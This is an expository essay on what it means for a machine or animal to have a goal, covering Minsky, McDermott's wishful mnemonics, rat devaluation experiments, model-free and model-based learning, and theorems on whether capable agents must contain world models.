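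Minsky also writes that it is futile to ask whether difference-engines *really* want things, because the distinction exists only in an observer's mind. He says the eighteenth-century physicist d'Alembert showed that one can predict a rolling ball's behavior perfectly by treating the ball as a difference-engine whose goal is to reduce its own energy.

This seems to conflict with what Minsky has just said about Builder. If we have to check whether Builder contains a description of a tower before we agree that it wants one, the answer depends on what is inside Builder, not on who is watching. The ball contains no description of a low-energy state, and the only one is in the physicist's notebook. Minsky may mean that once we know a machine has a stored description and a process that acts on it, there is no further fact about whether it really wants the outcome. That position is coherent and compatible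 with a real difference between the robot and the ball.

### Other ways to store a goal

A target state is usually incomplete. Minsky allows it to be a rough sketch of a future scene, a list of properties, or a single property. In the blocks puzzle, the goal mentions only A on B and B on C, but Gupta and Nau show how to fill in the rest: C is on the table and nothing is on A. The shortest plan for the completed description is also a shortest plan for the original one. In a kitchen, the missing details are harder to fill in. The goal "full mug beside the person who asked" doesn't mention the cereal, so a robot that emptied the cereal box onto the floor on its way to the mug would still achieve the goal as stored.

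A utility function can account for the cereal by giving a lower number to outcomes with a mess on the floor. It can also compare outcomes that all fall short, such as a half-full mug now and a full one in ten minutes. With a simple target state, both count as misses. Minsky quotes Benjamin Franklin's method for making similar comparisons without exact numbers. Franklin listed the reasons for and against a decision in two columns, then crossed out groups that balanced, such as one reason in favor and two against, until he could see which side had reasons left.

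A utility score gives less guidance about what to do than a difference engine's list. If the present situation scores 3 and the best possible one scores 10, the 7-point gap doesn't show that the system should look for a mug. A difference engine's list would include "mug is empty", which would lead it to the tap. A system with only a utility function has to think of possible actions, predict their outcomes and compare the scores.

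The robot could also learn to estimate the future reward for each situation. Suppose it receives a reward of 10 for handing over the mug, and a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step of delay. The situation just before the handover is then worth 10, the one before that 9, and the one before that 8.1. A robot that knew these numbers, and which action led to which situation, could reach the handover by always choosing the action that led to the situation with the highest value.

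The robot can learn the value of each situation by trial. Suppose its estimate for the second-to-last situation starts at 0, and it already knows the last one is worth 10. On each trip it moves the estimate halfway toward 0.9 × 10 = 9, which gives 4.5, then 6.75, then 7.875. After enough trips, the estimate is very close to 9. The robot now heads for the handover, but nothing in its table of numbers describes a mug or a person. If the user decides to have juice in a glass instead, an engineer can change a stored target state by editing a line. A robot using the learned numbers would keep bringing the mug of water until it had learned new ones.

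Engineers can also train a policy that takes the goal as an input alongside the camera image. The robot turns the request into a list of numbers, and the same trained network produces one movement when the list stands for a mug and another when it stands for a glass. This makes it easy to change the goal. However, training might not teach the network to use the input that its designers labelled "goal". If every request during training was for a mug, a network that ignored the request would have done as well as one that used it.

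### A data structure called GOAL

The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about such labels in 1976, calling them wishful mnemonics. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his warning that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question". He said the same of data structures called "GOAL". He thought the researcher should instead call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone can be persuaded that it does some part of understanding. Ireson-Paine's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a short piece about McDermott's paper of the same name, explains that wishful mnemonics describe what programmers would like a program to do, and notes that McDermott admitted to this sort of mistake himself. The General Problem Solver is an example. *AI Meets Natural Stupidity Revisited* (Shwartz, 2020) describes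 it as a pioneering achievement that fell far short of its name.

The habit may be more than carelessness. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes Phil Agre, who argued in 1997 that the practical purpose of AI is to build systems whose operation people can narrate "using intentional vocabulary". He did not think anyone was being deliberately deceptive. Mitchell's more recent examples include DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis's remark that the goal of AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, was to beat the best human players. She accepts that such talk can be shorthand, but thinks it can influence even experts' ideas of how closely their systems resemble people.

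McDermott is right that calling a data structure GOAL does not make it a goal. If an engineer replaces GOAL with G0034 throughout the robot's program, the robot will move exactly as before. But this also means that if the robot had a goal before the change, it still has one. Given his objection, an engineer who says the robot has a goal has to prove it from what the data structure does.

Suppose a robot follows a fixed script of movements, and a line in its memory reads "GOAL: full mug beside the person who asked". The program only prints this line on a screen. Everything is in its usual place, so the robot delivers the mug. The outcome matches the stored goal, but the stored goal did not help bring it about. In a similar example from Hobbs and Gordon, Pat wants to meet Chris and drives to a grocery store where, unknown to Pat, Chris is shopping. The drive leads to the meeting, but Pat wasn't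 trying to meet Chris by driving there, because wanting to meet Chris didn't cause the drive.

The structure must therefore affect what the robot does, but that isn't enough. Suppose the line selects one of two scripts, so that "mug" starts one and "glass" starts the other. Changing the line changes the behaviour, but the words only switch between scripts. With "mug" selected, the robot will set off to fetch a mug even if a full one is already beside the person.

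In a difference-engine, the program compares a stored description of the wanted state, such as a full mug beside a person, with the present situation. The mismatches determine which techniques the robot uses and which subgoals it forms, and the robot stops when none remain. An engineer can test each of these links by editing the description, moving the mug, or putting a full mug beside the person before the robot starts. If the robot responds appropriately in a wide range of such tests, the description functions as a goal, whatever it is called. Where a trained network has no labelled description to edit, researchers first have to find the corresponding state.

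McDermott's warning also applies to the words inside the description. The faulty robot that goes after the salt cellar may have a line that reads "mug". But if the part of the program that compares the line with the camera image accepts any white cylinder, the line has the same effect as one that reads "white cylinder".

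## Wanting an outcome: tests from animal learning

A rat's memory has no labelled line to edit, but an experimenter can make the rat feel disgust for the food it has been working for and then see whether it keeps working. Psychologists use tests like this to distinguish goal-directed actions, which an animal performs for their outcomes, from habits, which a familiar situation triggers regardless of the outcome.

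Okasha uses two criteria from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson to define a goal-directed action. The goal criterion requires the action to depend on whether its outcome is "currently a goal for the animal". The instrumental criterion requires it to depend on whether the action still causes that outcome. A rat that presses a lever for food meets the goal criterion if it presses less once it no longer wants the food. It meets the instrumental criterion if it learns to switch to pulling a chain when the chain starts producing the food instead of the lever. Nagel used "goal-directed" more broadly and would have counted an insect flying toward a light.

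### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. The experimenters then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food earned by pressing, and the control group an aversion to the other food. The usual way to create such an aversion is to let a rat eat the food and then inject the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill.

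Back at the lever, the rats with an aversion to the food it had produced pressed less than the controls. The controls had an aversion to a food that they had also eaten during training but that the lever had not produced. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must therefore have learned something about which food the lever produced.

An older theory, Edward Thorndike's law of effect, can't explain this. According to this theory, a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, so that the sight of the lever comes to trigger pressing. The food strengthens the link but isn't part of it, so a rat that had learned only the link would press as much as before.

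The lever produced no food during the test. If it had, the nasty taste after each press could have discouraged even a rat that pressed purely from habit. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, show the difference this makes. Sixteen thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Eight received an injection of lithium chloride straight after the sugar session, and eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test the next day without sugar, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but the first just as much. When sugar was available again in a later session, they soon performed both actions less. If the rats had been tested only with sugar available,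 both actions would have seemed to depend on what they wanted.

The rats may have kept performing the first action because they had not tasted the sugar since falling ill. In a follow-up experiment, rats that drank sugar water again before the test performed the first action less than rats that drank plain water. Earlier work by Balleine and Dickinson had also found that illness reduced lever pressing only in rats that had tasted the food again. Robert Rescorla found a reduction without a second tasting, and Balleine and colleagues suspect that whether rats need one depends on how close the action comes to the food. If they are right, some of a rat's actions depend on its latest estimate of how good the food is, and that estimate can be out of date.

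### When wanting gives way to habit

Adams also found that after moderate training, rats press less when the food loses its value, but after extensive training they keep pressing. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, adds that an extensively trained rat would reject the pellet if someone offered it. The same movement by the same animal can therefore be goal-directed at first and later become a habit.

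Habit formation depends on more than the amount of practice. When rats can press at any time during a long session, as is common, habits can appear after about 360 pairings of a press with food. Bouton and his colleagues instead made food available only during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 pairings, their rats still pressed less when they had an aversion to the food. Because of how the food was timed, about half the tones ended without any. When the experimenters arranged for every tone to bring at least one pellet, a habit did form, even though these rats had the same total number of pairings as rats rewarded in only half the tones.

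Bouton proposes that habits form when the reward becomes predictable and animals stop attending to what they are doing. A rival view, associated with Dickinson, is that habits form when pressing faster or slower no longer makes much difference to how often food arrives. This view has some difficulty explaining the habits that formed in the tone experiments, because the rats could earn food only by pressing during the tone, so their pressing and their food stayed closely related. Bouton also reports that unexpected food or a change of surroundings can reverse a habit, making pressing depend on the value of the food again. This suggests that long practice suppresses the knowledge of what the lever is for without erasing it.

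A failed devaluation test doesn't always indicate a habit, either. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, a study of lever pressing in rats, found that rats with 16 sessions of training pressed less for devalued food, while rats with 31 sessions did not. But rats with two or eight sessions also failed to press less, and they didn't clearly prefer the lever they knew to an unfamiliar one. They may not yet have learned what the familiar lever did. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that psychologists have no established positive test for habit and infer it from failure on the tests for goal-directed action.

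Habits have been surprisingly hard to produce in experiments on people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues taught volunteers to press keys for two snacks when they saw certain patterns on a screen. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Each then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group was more inclined to keep pressing for that snack.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to show that longer training produces habits in people, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to the wrist. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. If long practice had created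 a habit, the students with more of it should have been likelier to press the pedal for the disconnected wrist, but they weren't. Two of the other attempts used Tricomi's own task.

These failures don't show that people lack habits, since thirty-three trials is very little practice compared with years of reaching for the same light switch. But they make it harder to interpret studies in which people with compulsive disorders keep responding for things they no longer want. De Wit and colleagues suggest that the cause may be weak goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits, and a test that only detects the absence of goal-directed control can't distinguish between the two.

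### A stored value and a computed one

Computer scientists had meanwhile developed two ways for a machine to choose actions that earn reward. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan matched one, model-free learning, to habit and the other, model-based learning, to goal-directed action. This pairing, which Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe, became standard. A model-free learner chooses actions by the rewards each has brought in the past. A model-based learner also has information about what each action leads to, and uses it to work out the action's value.

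Suppose that pressing a lever yields a pellet with probability 0.9, and that a pellet is worth 1. After enough practice, the model-free learner has stored a value of about 0.9 for pressing. The model-based learner has stored the probability and the worth of a pellet separately, and multiplies them when it chooses, which gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. So far, an observer could not tell the two learners apart.

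Now the pellet's value falls from 1 to 0. The model-based learner computes 0.9 × 0 = 0 and stops pressing, if pressing takes some effort. The model-free learner still has 0.9 stored for pressing, so it keeps pressing. That number summarizes past rewards and contains no information about pellets, so learning that pellets are bad doesn't change it.

The model-free learner's stored value would change if it kept pressing. After each press in the table, the learner moves that value halfway toward the reward it received.

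| Learner and test | Pellet still worth 1 | Pellet now worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, food delivered | stays around 0.9 | 0.9, 0.45, 0.225 |
| Model-free, no food | 0.9, 0.45, 0.225 | 0.9, 0.45, 0.225 |
| Model-based, no food | starts at 0.9, then falls | 0 from the start |

If the test delivers food, the model-free learner soon presses less for the spoiled pellet than for the good one, so it looks goal-directed. If the test delivers no food, the value the learner assigns to pressing falls at the same rate in both cases, because pressing no longer produces a pellet. A difference between the groups in a test without food is therefore evidence that the learner is using information about the outcome.

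Researchers test the instrumental criterion with a separate procedure called contingency degradation. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the standard version. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then gives it the same food whether or not it presses. Suppose food used to follow a press with probability 0.9 and never came without one. If it now comes with probability 0.9 either way, pressing gains the animal nothing. Animals press less after this change, which researchers usually take as evidence that they keep track of what the lever causes.

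That conclusion may be too quick, because the food keeps coming while the animal adjusts, which lets a model-free learner adjust too. If the learner stores a value for waiting as well as one for pressing, free food will raise the value of waiting to 0.9, and it will have no reason to press. Powers would explain the drop in pressing differently, since in his theory a rat already getting food at its preferred rate has no error to correct. The devaluation test is more informative here because it gives the animal no chance to learn by doing.

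Even the devaluation test can mislead if the animal has experienced the change before. *steering subsystems capabilities agency and alignment*, an essay on the AI Alignment research site LessWrong, gives the example of someone who no longer opens the fridge when full, having learned that it isn't rewarding then. A model-free learner that can sense its own fullness could store one value for the fridge when hungry and another when full, and so seem to care about the food. Experimenters can make this less likely by choosing the comparison carefully. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice fed for 45 minutes before each test on either the flavour of liquid food they had earned by pressing a lever or another flavour. They ate about the same amount each time, so being full could not explain why mice with limited training pressed less after eating the flavour that the lever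 had produced.

The match between habit and model-free learning isn't exact either. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, describes a long-standing difference in how experimenters and modellers define habit. For experimenters, a habit forms when an animal regularly performs an action in the same context, regardless of the outcome. But a model-free learner stores estimates of reward. A robot that repeated whatever it had done most often in a given spot would have a habit in the experimenters' sense without storing any such estimates.

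### Trained by reward, or wanting it?

Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards, which are numbers that measure how well it is doing but don't specify what it should have done. Supervised learning instead gives the system the correct answer for each example. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning can produce agents, which have goals, but that supervised learning cannot.

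Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action. A bird that finds red pellets tasty may learn to peck whenever its visual system is in the state that red pellets cause. Dretske counts the pecking as an action because the bird learned to respond to that state, partly because the state goes with red pellets. Butlin thinks this account counts too many things as actions. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Pictures of pandas produce a certain pattern of activity in the network, and training has connected that pattern to the label "panda" because the two go together. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

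Butlin says AlexNet lacks any use for the consequences of its outputs. Labelling one picture "panda" has no effect on which picture comes next, and the training wouldn't take account of any such effect. He contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. A move in a game changes what appears on the screen next, and a move that earns no points may still be needed to earn points later.

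DQN learns this by estimating Q(*s*, *a*), the total reward it can expect after action *a* in situation *s*, with later rewards counting for less. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the immediate reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Q(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the next situation. The mug-fetching robot learned its numbers by much the same rule. DQN raises its estimate for a move that scores no points if the move leads somewhere more promising than it had expected. In this way, DQN comes to choose moves *because* they help to bring about later rewards. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental, and he holds that a system is an agent only if learning of this kind explains what it does.

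This makes agency depend on a system's past. Engineers could use supervised learning to train another network to copy DQN's recorded moves. Even if the copy played identically, Butlin would deny that it was an agent, because its training never depended on what the moves led to. For a similar reason, he denies that a language model trained only to predict the next word is an agent. DQN would remain an agent if engineers stopped its learning, because its past learning would still explain its moves.

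DQN fails Dickinson's standard, though. It is model-free, so when the worth of an outcome changes, its behaviour stays the same until it has learned new values. Butlin says his account of goals is not meant to distinguish goal-directed from habitual behaviour, so DQN could be an agent in his sense while everything it does is a habit in Dickinson's. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is stricter, and holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would result from its actions. A recent theorem implies that agents able to pursue many goals must contain such a model.

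Butlin also discusses R-Max, a learner that does better on Dickinson's test. It keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the reward to expect in each situation. To choose an action, it looks a fixed number of steps ahead at the possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the most reward. If an engineer changes the entry for "pellet in tray" from 1 to 0, R-Max will stop pressing the lever at its next choice. Otherwise, it has to visit the tray and get no reward from the pellet before it stops pressing, rather like the rats that had to taste the sugar again.

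Reward trained all these systems, but that doesn't show that they want reward, because reward can shape a system without being something the system is directed toward. If engineers stopped DQN's learning after training and disconnected the score, it would play exactly as before, because the score had its effect by changing the stored values, and those would still be there. R-Max does use its estimates of reward when it plans, but it plans to reach a situation that has a high number in its table, such as a pellet in the tray. If the reward signal stopped and the table stayed the same, it would still head for the pellet. Whether a trained system wants reward, the things that used to bring it, or nothing at all depends on what it learned.

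### Plovers and spiders

Dickinson argues that rats meet both of his criteria, but Okasha thinks the instrumental criterion is too strict. He cites the same argument by Peter Carruthers and by Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff. An animal needs to learn what its actions cause in order to reason "if I did this, I would get that", but Okasha says it needs less than that to act on something like a belief and a desire.

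When a predator comes near its young, the piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing and leads the predator away, adjusting the display to the predator's position and movements. Carolyn Ristau, who studied these birds, thinks the best explanation is that the plover wants to draw the predator off. Suppose an experimenter used a mechanical fox that headed for the nest whenever the bird displayed, and the plover never learned to stop. The plover would fail Dickinson's instrumental criterion, but it might still have wanted the fox to go away and been unable to learn that its one method had stopped working. However, a bird with a fixed response to foxes would fail in the same way, and the criterion was meant to exclude such responses.

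Okasha prefers a looser standard, under which behaviour counts as goal-directed if it is so flexible and seems so intelligent that it can't feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires. He admits this is vague. Whether behaviour qualifies also depends on how good people are at thinking of other explanations, as one of his examples shows.

*Portia* is a genus of hunting spiders that make long detours to reach their prey. According to Louise Barrett, whose account Okasha reports, experiments showed that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, rather than planning its route in advance. In its usual surroundings, this rule takes it to the prey by the most direct route. The spider seems to plan because it appears to look over the ground carefully before it starts, and it will take a route on which it loses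 sight of its prey. Before anyone had found the rule, it would have been a good candidate for meeting Okasha's looser standard.

If Barrett is right, the spider does not plan its route, but it could still want the prey at the end of it. An experimenter could give spiders an aversion to one kind of prey and see whether they still set off after it. A spider that stayed put would be responding to the prey's current value, even if it could reach prey only by following the lines.

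## Whether pursuing many goals requires a model of the world

*Portia* seems to reach its prey by following horizontal lines, without information about where each turn will lead. A robot that only fetched the same mug could perhaps manage with a few such rules. But people will also ask it to bring a clean plate or close a window, and rules for fetching a mug won't help much with the window. Information about what would follow from each action, which engineers call a world model, would help with all these tasks. For more than fifty years, theorists have been trying to prove that a capable enough system must have one.

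### Every good regulator

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is an influential attempt to show that a good controller must model what it controls. Suppose the weather can be warm, mild or cold, and a controller can set a heater to off, low or high. The outcome is the room's temperature. Conant and Ashby count the controller as successful if the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure this variation by its entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more scattered.

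A heating controller that chooses off on warm days, low on mild days and high on cold days might keep a room at 20 degrees. If it sometimes chose high on a mild day, the room would sometimes reach 26, and the temperature would vary less if the controller always chose the setting that gives the more common temperature. An optimal controller therefore always produces the same temperature in the same weather. If two settings have the same effect, it can always use one of them without doing worse. So the simplest optimal controller follows a fixed rule that assigns one setting to each kind of weather, and Conant and Ashby call such a controller a model of the weather. They concluded that a brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

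They also argued that correcting errors is an inferior way to regulate, because the error has to happen first. A cow's brain responds to a fall in blood temperature by making the muscles and liver generate heat. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its blood gets warmer without cooling first, because its skin senses the cold.

The theorem is much weaker than its title. Conant and Ashby themselves noted that a needlessly complicated controller could do equally well. On warm days, for example, it might switch at random between two settings with the same effect. Only some good regulators therefore have to be models, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the fixed rule could assign the same action to every state. In a deep cellar that the weather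 doesn't affect, a heater stuck on low would be an optimal regulator and so count as a model of the weather.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he has seen in mathematics. He notes that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state. A device that only copied this state to its output would therefore count as a model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, thinks the definition leaves out prediction. In his view, a model must make predictions that represent things in the target system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. The stuck heater makes no predictions, so it would not count as a model on this view.

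### Looking again

Around 1990, the roboticist Rodney Brooks was building robots that acted without a central model. As Richens and colleagues summarize his position, the world is its own best model, and intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action without explicit representations of the world. A kitchen robot built this way would turn when its sensors detected a chair, rather than rely on a stored map that might be out of date.

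Researchers in artificial life have built many other agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues use a new theorem to reconcile these agents with the claim that every good regulator has a model, but they do so by redefining "model". They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as signals arrive. However, the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem doesn't show that Brooks was wrong about what his robots needed inside them.

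The robot can't always look again. Suppose it passes through the kitchen in the morning, then gets a request that afternoon in another room and must decide which way to go. If every request were for a mug, it would need to remember only where the mug was. Wentworth proves a version of the good regulator theorem for cases like this, in which information arrives before the task and memory is limited.

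His main condition is that the tasks are varied enough. Whenever two sets of observations support different probabilities about the state of the kitchen, the best choice must differ for at least one possible request. Under this condition, the smallest memory that still allows the best choice every time must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities that the morning's observations support. That is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model, and the robot needs it because it doesn't know in advance what it will have to do.

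### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues proved a different result, about the effects of actions. Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states. It chooses an action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. These probabilities don't change over time. The agent always observes which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

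The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of such subgoals, and a goal can also include alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest alternative. For example, "pick up the mug, then fill it, then reach the person" has a depth of 3.

A goal-conditioned agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far, and gives an action. Richens and colleagues require that, for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

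They prove that the policy of such an agent determines the probability of every outcome of every action, to within a certain error. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate that someone recovers from the policy, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

A researcher can recover the estimates by giving the agent various goals and seeing what it does first, without looking inside the agent or knowing how it was trained.

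### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose the kitchen robot's grasp holds a wet mug with probability 0.7. A researcher gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can beep and then make 100 grasps of which at most *k* succeed, or flash a light and then make 100 grasps of which more than *k* succeed. It has to make the same grasp every time, so after it beeps or flashes, the result depends on luck. Its first action shows which alternative it is pursuing.

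| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02 | 0.98 | flash |
| 69 | 0.45 | 0.55 | flash |
| 70 | 0.54 | 0.46 | beep |
| 80 | 0.99 | 0.01 | beep |

A perfect agent switches from flashing to beeping at *k* = 70, so the researcher can infer that the chance of a successful grasp is about 0.7. The paper uses the same construction, except that one of its two opening actions is the action being tested, and its estimate subtracts a half from *k* before dividing by 100, which gives 0.695. Each attempt counts as two subgoals, one for getting into position and acting and one for the result, so 100 attempts plus the opening action make a goal of depth 201.

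An imperfect agent can't switch far from the right place. With δ = 0.1, it still has to switch at exactly 70. If it flashed at 70, it would succeed at most 46 per cent of the time, but it needs at least nine-tenths of 54 per cent, or about 48 per cent. With δ = 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 68 to 72.

The general formula allows for larger errors than this example. For *P* = 0.7, it gives these limits:

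| Attempts (depth of goal) | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (21) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 100 (201) | 0.048 | 0.065 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 (20,001) | 0.0048 | 0.0065 | 0.014 |

Making the goals 100 times longer cuts the error to about a tenth. Even an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible policy reveals the probability to within 0.014, provided it maintains that relative success rate on very long goals. For a nearly perfect agent, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/*n*.

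The agent can remain ignorant of rare events. Suppose the gripper picks up two mugs at once in one grasp out of 1,000. The chance that this never happens in 100 grasps is about 90 per cent, so a good agent would bet on "never", as it would if the event were impossible. Its choices would differ between the two cases only if it were competent at longer goals.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random activity. With goals up to the greatest depth tested, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the agents with the least training and 0.031 for those with the most. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. However, the agents already planned with learned models,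 although the procedure had no access to them. The experiment shows that a model can be recovered from an agent's choices, but it provides no independent evidence that agents built without models acquire them.

### In what sense the agent contains a model

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only one-step goals. Suppose a robot has to choose the grip that is more likely to hold at the next moment. If two grips are equally likely to hold, either choice is optimal, whether both hold nine times in ten or one time in ten. Richens and colleagues use cases like this to prove that even a perfect agent for one-step goals may reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to succeed.

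For agents with longer goals, the word "contain" in the paper's title could mislead, because a policy can determine the probabilities without any part of the agent storing them. Similarly, a town's latitude can be worked out from a year's sunrise and sunset times, even though the timetable has no entry for it. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. By Thobani's standard, they would still have to show that the agent can use the predictions. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, an essay on the earlier theorem and some of its variants, similarly argues that these results on their own may help to describe agent-like behaviour but don't establish anything about inner structure.

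Inconsistent use of the term "world model" makes this question harder to answer. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use it for everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a world model.

In practice, an agent that can handle every goal up to a large depth probably stores something like a model. The alternative would be a table with a separate entry for each goal, and the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that the table would soon exceed any physical memory. This argument relies on limited memory, like Wentworth's, and isn't part of the 2025 proof. It also doesn't show what form the stored information takes. A network could store general facts about grasping and calculate each probability as needed.

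### Agents that guess or can't see

The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always knows its state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomize, the new proof requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between beeping and flashing would always do at least half as well as the best policy, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error limit is also larger. With 100 attempts, *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.074 instead of 0.048.

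The extension to hidden states is stranger, because it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that for the goals used in the proof, the agent can move at random after its first action. With unlimited time, it will get into position often enough by chance. It has to know which alternative is more likely to succeed, but it doesn't have to know where it is or whether it has achieved the goal.

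The result depends on defining goals by the true state of the world. If the goal is for the camera to *show* a full mug, and the camera shows the same grey blur whatever happens, the best policy doesn't depend on how grasping works, so an observer can't recover the probabilities from it. Cifuentes also suggests that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

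Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The researcher can ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If a grasp succeeds with probability 0.7, three successes in a row have a chance of 0.34 and a single failure has a chance of 0.30, so a perfect agent chooses the three successes. Four successes in a row have a chance of only 0.24, so the agent chooses the single failure over them. From these two choices, the researcher can work out that the probability of a successful grasp is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

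### How much the kitchen robot has to know

A robot with one errand in a familiar kitchen may need no world model, and Brooks's approach could work well for it. A robot that can carry out almost any long errand about as well as possible has to make decisions that depend on how likely each action is to work, such as whether to keep trying to grasp a wet mug or go to another room for a dry one. If it makes these decisions well across enough different errands, its behaviour contains detailed information about the kitchen, even if its makers never gave it a model.

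A real kitchen doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions. The robot must be able to get from any state to any other, but it can't make a smashed mug whole again. The chances of each outcome must also stay fixed, but they change as the robot's grippers wear out. The theorem is better evidence about robots that do repeatable tasks with unbreakable mugs than about robots that must handle everything that could happen in a house.

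A world model does not supply a goal. The same information about grasping and pouring would help a robot fill a mug or empty it onto the floor. Richens and colleagues start with an agent whose goal they know and use its policy to recover the model. If the robot had misinterpreted the request and pursued another goal, they could recover the wrong probabilities even though its choices were sensible for that goal.

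The theorem also assumes a given list of states, such as "mug in gripper" and "mug on table". But a camera gives the robot millions of brightness values, and something has to turn them into states that are useful for fetching a mug.

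## Describing a scene by what it offers for the task

Suppose the robot has software that turns the camera image into a list of names: mug, tap, cereal box, newspaper. The list could be correct and still leave the robot stuck, because the robot also needs to know that the box is in its way and light enough to push.

In *Seeing is Believing*, Brand, Birnbaum and Cooper (1992) distinguished visual recognition, which is identifying what is out there, from visual understanding, which is working out what is happening or could happen in a scene and how the viewer can usefully interact with it. They thought of recognition as a shortcut, although it can look like the more basic ability because people name things so easily. Someone who has worked out once what a handle does can deal with the next handle from memory, and Brand and his colleagues wanted to explain how that person worked it out the first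 time.

What a scene offers depends on the viewer's goals as well as the scene itself. In *Integrated Processing in Planning and Understanding*, Birnbaum (1986) argued that a program should use its own goals to decide which inferences are worth drawing. He also thought that a program planning dinner should check what food and utensils are available before it works out the details of a menu.

### Why isn't it falling down?

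Even a scene in which nothing moves needs explaining, because gravity is pulling on everything in it. In *Using causal scene analysis to direct focus of attention*, Birnbaum, Brand and Cooper (1993) used simple everyday physics to work out what supports what, and so why things aren't moving.

An object stays up if its centre of gravity lies above the area spanned by its supports. Suppose a tray 60 centimetres long rests on two tins. Measured from the tray's left end, one tin extends from 5 to 15 centimetres and the other from 35 to 45. The tray's centre of gravity is at 30, between the tins, so it stays up. If a robot takes the left tin, the tray will tip over. But if a kettle as heavy as the tray stands at the 50-centimetre mark, the combined centre of gravity is at 40, directly above the right tin. The robot can then take the left tin safely, even though that tin looks the same as before.

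*Looking for Trouble* (Birnbaum, Brand and Cooper, 1993) describes a program that produces explanations of this kind for complicated stacks of blocks. The program explores a stack bit by bit, picks out arches and cantilevers (beams supported at only one end), and explains why the stack stands and what each block contributes. It also uses physics to decide where to look. If a block seems to have nothing under it, the explanation has a gap, and the program can look where a support ought to be.

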